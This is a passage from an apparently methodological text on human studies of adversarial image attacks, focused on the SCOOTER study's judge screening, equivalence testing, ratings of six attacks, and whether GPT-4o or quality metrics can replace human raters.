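A comparison of two target networks should start with the same source photographs. If researchers keep only successful attacks, each network ends up with its own set of pictures, as in the Oxford study of generated digits. Suppose an attack fools network A on 90 of 100 photographs and network B on 40. Showing judges only the photographs on which the attack fooled both networks is fairer than showing all 90 and all 40, but it leaves out the 60 on which the attack failed against B. Raising the strength on each photograph until the attack works, as Linsley and colleagues did, keeps all 100.

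The attacks should also succeed equally often and to the same degree. Göpfert and colleagues ran their attacks until the network gave the wrong label with 99 per cent confidence, and they list this confidence among the factors that determine whether people notice a change. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips will usually make less visible changes. If the attack on one network stops there and the attack on the other continues to 99 per cent, fooling the second network will seem to require more visible changes than it does.

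Researchers often can't match both attack strength and success across two networks, because the harder network needs a stronger attack for the same success. They can instead compare detection twice, once at equal success and once at equal strength. The difference at equal success shows how much more detectable an attack must be to defeat the harder network. The difference at equal strength shows whether changes of the same size are more noticeable when they target one of the networks. Researchers should make these comparisons at several strengths, because *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) notes that the strength chosen can affect which network looks more robust.

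As in a comparison of two attacks, the same judges should see images made for each network, mixed with clean ones. To keep judges from comparing two versions of a photograph, half can see it altered to fool network A and half to fool network B, with the two groups switching networks for the next photograph.

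## Rating scales and equivalence tests: the SCOOTER study of six attacks

The comparisons so far test whether two rates differ. To claim that an attack's images look genuine, a researcher instead needs evidence that people see them and real photographs as nearly the same. Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER to provide that evidence. In their study, 346 people rated real photographs and adversarial images from six attacks on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). To pass, an attack's images had to score within 0.2 points of the real photographs. None of the six passed, and the closest scored 1.1 points below the photographs.

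### Screening the judges

As in the earlier tests, careless answers make an attack look better than it is. If a tenth of the judges rate every image at random, the gap between the average ratings of real and adversarial images shrinks by about a tenth. Fazlija and colleagues therefore screened their judges more strictly than any study described so far.

The SCOOTER researchers used Prolific to recruit people who reported being fluent in English and not colour-blind, and who used a desktop or laptop computer. Each recruit first took a colour-vision test of five dotted images, four with a hidden digit and one without. They then read instructions with examples and had to pick the modified photograph in each of six practice pairs. The researchers edited these practice photographs by hand so that nobody would learn the typical flaws of a particular attack.

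Those who passed rated 106 images, one at a time. Fifty were real, fifty came from one attack, and six were attention checks. Three of the checks were photographs with obvious, severe damage, which judges had to rate as modified. The other three had an instruction written across them to choose a particular rating.

The table shows how many people each screening step excluded across the six experiments, and the pay rates the researchers settled on after the first two.

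| Stage | Needed to pass | People lost | Pay if they stopped here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-vision test | 5 of 5 | 104 | £0.10 |
| Comprehension check | 5 of 6 pairs | 117 | £0.90 |
| Attention checks | 5 of 6 | 25 | £1.73 |
| Left early or had technical problems | – | 81 | varied |
| Finished and counted | – | 346 | £2.70 |

These counts add up to 673 recruits, of whom 49 per cent are missing from the results. The paper's totals of people invited add up to 599, which would mean 42 per cent are missing. In four of the six experiments the individual counts add up to more than the total, perhaps because some totals leave out people who failed the colour test.

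The screening checks filter out most people who click at random. Someone who guesses on every pair passes the comprehension check about 11 per cent of the time, and someone who then picks ratings at random passes the attention checks less than 1 per cent of the time. The colour test seems to have caught inattention as well as poor colour vision, since many people failed it by never choosing "I don't see a digit".

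Screening also changes whom the results describe. These judges had shown they could spot an edited photograph, and the instructions told them to look for signs such as unnatural colours and unusually sharp edges, and to count an ordinary social-media filter as a modification. Someone scrolling past the same picture might notice the odd colours but assume that a friend had used a filter. An attack that fails with these judges could still get past many casual viewers.

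The strictness of the comprehension check seems to have mattered little. In the third experiment, the researchers also admitted seven people who got only four of the six pairs right. Including their ratings would have raised the average for adversarial images from −1.67 to −1.65 and lowered the average for real images from 0.92 to 0.89.

### From a slider to five buttons

Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) first proposed a different design in *How Real Is Real?*, using a slider from −100 (complete certainty that an image was unmodified) to +100 (complete certainty that it was modified). They expected the task to take 13 minutes and planned to pay participants £7.60 an hour. They planned to recruit 690 people per attack to get at least ten ratings for each of 6,000 images, plus a margin of 15 per cent for poor-quality answers.

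The final version has five buttons, takes about 18 minutes and pays £9 an hour. It needs only 50 judges per attack, which costs about £215. With so few judges, most images get only a handful of ratings, so the study provides good evidence about an attack's average image but little about any single one.

Unlike a yes-or-no question, a rating separates a judge who is mildly suspicious from one who is certain. But averaging the ratings treats every step on the scale as equal. A drop of 0.2 could mean that one image in five was rated one step lower, such as "probably real" instead of "definitely real". It could also mean that about one image in fifteen was so bad that everyone rated it "definitely modified", while the rest were flawless.

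### Testing for sameness

Fazlija and colleagues call an attack Δ-imperceptible if people's overall perception of its images is practically equivalent to their perception of real images from the same source. They measure this by the gap

Δ = μ_real − μ_modified,

where each μ is an average rating. The images count as equivalent if Δ lies between a lower limit Δ_L of −0.2 and an upper limit Δ_U of +0.2.

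An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the gap is zero, so it cannot establish this. The two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the gap is too large, and the data have to rule that out in both directions. One test asks whether Δ is clearly above −0.2, and the other whether it is clearly below +0.2:

t_L = (Δ − Δ_L)/SE and t_U = (Δ − Δ_U)/SE,

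where SE is the standard error of the gap. With about 50 judges, t_L must be above roughly 1.7 and t_U below roughly −1.7. Both tests succeed at the 0.05 level exactly when the 90 per cent interval for the gap fits inside the margin. A small study has a wide interval and fails, so researchers have a reason to collect enough data.

The stAdv study of bent photographs shows how the two kinds of test can give different answers. If its answers were independent, its score of 47.0 per cent was significantly different from 50. But the 90 per cent interval runs from 45.4 to 48.6, so with a margin of five points stAdv would also pass an equivalence test. There is no contradiction, because a difference can be real and still too small to matter. (The researchers had set no such margin, and one chosen after seeing the data proves nothing.)

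For a full example from SCOOTER, take GA-DMI-FSA, an attack that Fazlija and colleagues tested in an extra, seventh experiment. Fifty judges gave its images an average of −0.518 and real photographs an average of 0.487, so the gap is 1.006. The researchers estimated the standard error with a mixed-effects model. They don't print it, but their two p-values imply a figure of about 0.209. Then

t_L = (1.006 + 0.2)/0.209 = 5.8

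and

t_U = (1.006 − 0.2)/0.209 = 3.9.

The first test succeeds with a p-value of about 0.0000002, so judges did not find the adversarial images more convincing than the real ones by 0.2 points or more. The second test succeeds only if its statistic is below −1.7. The statistic was 3.9, which gives a p-value of 0.99985, so the attack fails.

Failing an equivalence test does not by itself show that a difference exists. Even altered images that looked exactly as genuine as real ones would fail if only three people had judged them. Fazlija and colleagues are therefore wrong to take the non-significant upper tests as an indication that the gaps exceed the margin. Their conclusion is still right, because the gaps are so large. For GA-DMI-FSA, the 90 per cent interval runs from about 0.66 to 1.36, entirely above the margin of 0.2. For each of the six main attacks, the upper test has a p-value of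 1.000 to three decimals, so a test in the opposite direction, for a gap larger than 0.2, would have a p-value below 0.001.

### Results for the six attacks

Each attack altered the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs to make a ResNet-50 classifier mislabel them. The classifier had been trained on adversarial images and resisted small pixel changes. Judges saw only images that had fooled it.

Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv, by Hosseini and Poovendran, randomly shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, up to 1,000 times, until the network makes a mistake. It is unrelated to the SemanticAdv attack on faces. NCF recolours each part of a scene with colours typical of that kind of object. cAdv, by Bhattad and colleagues, also recolours the image.

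The other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack adjusts the compressed version of a photograph inside such a model. ACA does something similar, but its results only vaguely resemble the original. AdvPP fine-tunes a diffusion model on a single photograph to produce close variants, then steers it towards variants that the target network mislabels.

| Attack | Success against the network | Real photographs, average rating | Adversarial images, average rating | Gap |
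|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| cAdv | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| SemAdv | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| ACA | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| GA-DMI-FSA (extra experiment) | 4% | 0.49 | −0.52 | 1.01 |

The researchers had expected the more sophisticated attacks to be more convincing. AdvPP fits that expectation, but SemAdv, the simplest attack, has a smaller gap than NCF, cAdv and DiffAttack.

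Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Fazlija and colleagues describe cAdv's changes as slightly less visible than NCF's because cAdv's gap is 0.12 points smaller. The standard error of that difference, estimated from the variation among judges, is about 0.10, so chance could easily explain it.

SCOOTER also concludes that an attack's success against the network does not correlate with how well it escapes human notice, but the study's figures suggest that more successful attacks are easier to notice. Across the seven attacks, those that fooled the network more often tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (p = 0.03). Seven attacks is a small sample, but the studies of attack strength found the same trade-off within single attacks.

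### What the attacks' own papers had reported

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023) introduced AdvPP in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* and wrote that it "remains minimally detectable to human observers". Their human study used 1,000 photographs. Annotators saw an original beside its altered version and had ten seconds to say which one a computer had modified.

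| Attack | Evasion rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPP, weakest setting | 31.2% | 0.69 |
| AdvPP, middle setting | 28.3% | 0.81 |
| AdvPP, strongest setting | 25.4% | 0.94 |
| cAdv | 16.9% | 1.35 |
| ACE | 11.2% | 1.72 |
| ColorFool | 6.7% | 2.12 |
| NCF | 2.6% | 2.75 |

Zhang and colleagues point out that annotators would identify a perfect forgery in 50 per cent of trials. The annotators identified AdvPP's images in about 70 per cent. These images were clearly harder to identify than those from the four rival attacks, all of which change colours, so "minimally detectable" is a better description of how AdvPP compares with those attacks than of how often its images went undetected.

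In SCOOTER, judges' ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 points, so AdvPP's gap of 1.1 points is about 0.9 standard deviations, close to the d′ of 0.7 to 0.9 in the table. The two teams used different judges and tasks but found about the same visibility, and they disagree mainly over how to describe it.

The agreement is also evidence against Fazlija and colleagues' claim that no earlier human study offered statistically significant insights. If annotators judged each pair at least once, AdvPP's lead over cAdv is more than seven standard errors. The earlier studies often lacked screening, a fixed margin or full reporting, but some of the differences they found were large enough to trust.

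Evidence about cAdv is less consistent. In the original study by Bhattad and colleagues, judges preferred its images to real ones in up to 47.6 per cent of trials. In the test by Zhang and colleagues the figure was 16.9 per cent, and in SCOOTER its images scored almost as badly as NCF's. Bhattad and colleagues gave people three seconds and asked which picture looked more realistic, while Zhang and colleagues gave them ten and asked which one a computer had changed. A recoloured umbrella can look realistic and still be easy to identify when the original is next to it. SCOOTER's judges had no original for comparison, but they had been warned about unnatural colours, and the target network was harder to fool.

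Other papers on attacks that use diffusion models report human studies that did not measure realism. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, generate adversarial images from scratch and argue that successful ones should be imperceptible. In their user study on handwritten digits, they counted flipped labels, meaning images in which the generator had drawn the wrong digit. They found 102 in 1,000 images for AdvDiff, far fewer than the 425 in 1,000 for their version of the attack by Song and colleagues.

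Dai and colleagues assessed realism with automatic scores such as FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones (lower is better). Their attack raised the FID of a diffusion model's ImageNet pictures from 12.3 to 16.2, while a rival diffusion attack had an FID of 20.5.

In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2024) explicitly tested whether adversarial images keep their meaning. Their attack, ScoreAG, can alter a photograph or generate a new one. Sixty people on Prolific labelled 200 small CIFAR-10 images, and the most common answer counted as the human label. That label was correct for 94 per cent of the altered photographs, but for only 70 per cent of the adversarial images generated from scratch. It was also correct for 94 per cent of the images generated without the attack, so the attack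 itself seems to have made many images stop matching their intended label.

Each group contained only 50 images, so the 95 per cent interval for the 70 per cent figure runs from about 57 to 83 per cent. Kollovieh and colleagues noted that none of the papers on unrestricted attacks they compared with had run such a study, and urged others to make such studies standard.

A survey in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023) did ask about realism. It showed 87 people three images at a time: one real, one altered by PGD, and one altered by the paper's own method, Diff-PGD. They could tick every image they thought was realistic, and they ticked Diff-PGD's images more often than PGD's. Beating PGD is a modest achievement, because PGD leaves visible noise at high strengths.

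### Replacing the judges with software

Human studies are slow, and testing many attacks at £215 each is expensive, so Fazlija and colleagues tested two cheaper substitutes. One was GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can interpret images. They gave it the same guidelines as the judges and asked it to rate each image separately from −2 to +2. Rating all the images from one attack would cost at most about $5.

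| Images | Average human rating | Average GPT-4o rating | Share GPT-4o classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.87 | 1.81 | 96% |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29% |

When the attacks are ranked by their gap from real photographs, GPT-4o's ratings give nearly the same order as people's, with only DiffAttack out of place. But GPT-4o was least reliable on the attacks that were hardest for people, and it rated the average AdvPP image as more likely real than modified. A researcher could therefore use it to find out cheaply that an attack is crude, but would learn little from a favourable score for a very good attack. Newer models may do better, since some now beat people at spotting generated portraits.

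The other substitute was a set of automatic quality measures, several of which compare whole sets of images. The Fréchet distance, best known in its FID version, uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then compares the average and spread of the lists from two sets. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight such measures into one score, NCF came first by a wide margin and AdvPP and ACA came last, which was almost the reverse of the human ranking.

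Part of this reversal may come from how many images each attack supplied. NCF fooled the network with about 2,700 of the 2,966 photographs, and AdvPP with 241. A set that contains a version of nearly every real photograph will resemble the full collection more than a set a twelfth the size, however natural the individual images look. The Fréchet distances fit this explanation. They were 147 for NCF, between 548 and 793 for the three attacks with about 900 to 1,300 images, 1,329 for SemAdv with 422, and 1,865 for AdvPP. A fair test of these measures would use the same number of images, made from the same photographs, for every attack.

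The researchers also tried 15 measures that compare each altered image with its original, which avoids the problem. TOPIQ, the best overall, had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and less than 0.15 for the other four attacks. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that no existing measure can reliably replace human raters.

The warning is sensible, but noise in the human ratings also lowers these correlations. The NCF images that participants saw received fewer than two ratings each on average. If two ratings of the same image correlate at 0.12, as estimated earlier for generated photographs, even a perfect measure would reach a correlation of only about 0.4. Noise is a less convincing explanation for AdvPP, where each image received about ten ratings and TOPIQ's correlation with the ratings was still only 0.10.

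### Where the margin of 0.2 comes from

An equivalence margin should be the largest difference that doesn't matter. For an adversarial image, that might be the largest difference a viewer would overlook, or the largest that wouldn't change an attacker's plans. Fazlija and colleagues instead based their margin on the random variation in their data.

The SCOOTER study had between 61 and 74 judges in each of its first three experiments. The researchers drew 50 million random subsets of 50 judges from each group and calculated each subset's average rating of real photographs. They concluded that 50 judges are enough because these averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.03. The most extreme averages were nearly 0.2 points from the full group's average, so the researchers set the equivalence margin at ±0.2.

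Two subsets of 50 people from a group of 61 must share at least 39 of them, so their averages are bound to be similar. Had there been only 50 judges, every subset would have been identical and the spread would have been zero, however much a new group might have differed. The formula for sampling without replacement is

spread = (s/√n) · √(1 − n/N),

where n is the size of the subset, N the size of the group and s the standard deviation between judges. The first factor, s/√n, is the standard error for 50 newly recruited judges. For SemAdv, with N = 74, the second factor is 0.57 and the spread was 0.036, so the standard error is 0.036/0.57 = 0.063. The other two experiments give 0.061 and 0.067. The true uncertainty is therefore about twice what the simulation suggested.

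The margin also depends on how many subsets the computer drew. In 50 million draws from a bell curve, the most extreme value lies about 5.5 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.20 for SemAdv. In 1,000 draws, it would lie about 3.2 standard deviations away, giving a margin of about 0.12.

A margin of 0.2 is fairly demanding. It is about 0.16 standard deviations of the ratings, which would correspond to an evasion rate of about 45 per cent in a two-image test. Fifty judges are also enough to test against it. If nobody could tell an attack's images from real ones, each judge's general trust or suspicion would affect both averages equally and cancel out. The standard error of the gap between the averages would then be only about 0.03 or 0.04, so the attack would pass easily.

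None of this changes the verdict on the attacks tested so far, because their gaps are at least five times the margin. But whether an attack with a gap of 0.15 or 0.3 passes will depend on where the margin is set, and nobody has checked the margin against what viewers notice.

### Real photographs look worse in subtle company

Every experiment drew its real photographs from the same set of 2,966, so their average rating should have been about the same each time. It was between 0.92 and 1.03 when they were mixed with images from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF or DiffAttack, but 0.72 with images from ACA, 0.59 with AdvPP and 0.49 with GA-DMI-FSA. If judges varied as much in the AdvPP experiment as in the earlier ones, the drop from 0.92 to 0.59 is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

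The likely reason is that subtle forgeries make people doubt real photographs too, for instance when one is slightly blurred. If half the pictures have garish colours, the rest look genuine by comparison. Judges also took more than eight seconds per image with ACA and AdvPP, compared with about six in the other four main experiments.

Average ratings from different experiments are therefore not directly comparable. SemAdv's images scored higher than ACA's, at −1.06 against −1.16, but SemAdv's judges also rated the real photographs higher. The gap between adversarial images and real photographs in the same experiment was slightly smaller for ACA. This gap is the better measure, as Fazlija and colleagues recognise, but it may not fully correct for differences between groups of judges. Uncertain judges use the middle of the scale more, which pulls both averages towards zero and narrows the gap.

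AdvPP's images might also have scored higher if the same judges had seen them mixed with NCF's red lizards. SCOOTER cannot show whether this would happen, because each judge saw images from only one attack.

### One target network that was hard to fool

The researchers deliberately chose a robust network and photographs that it classified correctly with the highest confidence. Both choices make the attacks harder, and harder targets usually require larger changes to the image, so SCOOTER's images may look worse than the same attacks would produce against an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues report that AdvPP, at its weakest setting, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 84.5 per cent of photographs, compared with 8 per cent in SCOOTER.

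Fazlija and colleagues tested whether the results depended on the target by running the finished images through four ordinary networks and counting how many networks each image fooled. The rank correlations between this count and the image's average human rating were all between −0.16 and 0.08, so they concluded that the visibility of the changes is not specific to one target.

The check shows that images which fool several networks are about as visible as images which fool only one. But all of these images were made to defeat the robust network, so the check can't show how an image looks when the attacker only has to defeat an ordinary one.

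The two-image test by Zhang and colleagues gives some indication of the robust network's effect, because they made their images against an ordinary ResNet-50. AdvPP was about as visible in their test as in SCOOTER. cAdv had a d′ of 1.35 in their test, while its gap in SCOOTER was about 2.5 standard deviations of the ratings. Yet the changes should have been easier to find in their test, because annotators saw the original photograph beside the altered one. The robust network therefore probably made cAdv look worse, but measuring by how much would require showing the same judges images made for both networks.
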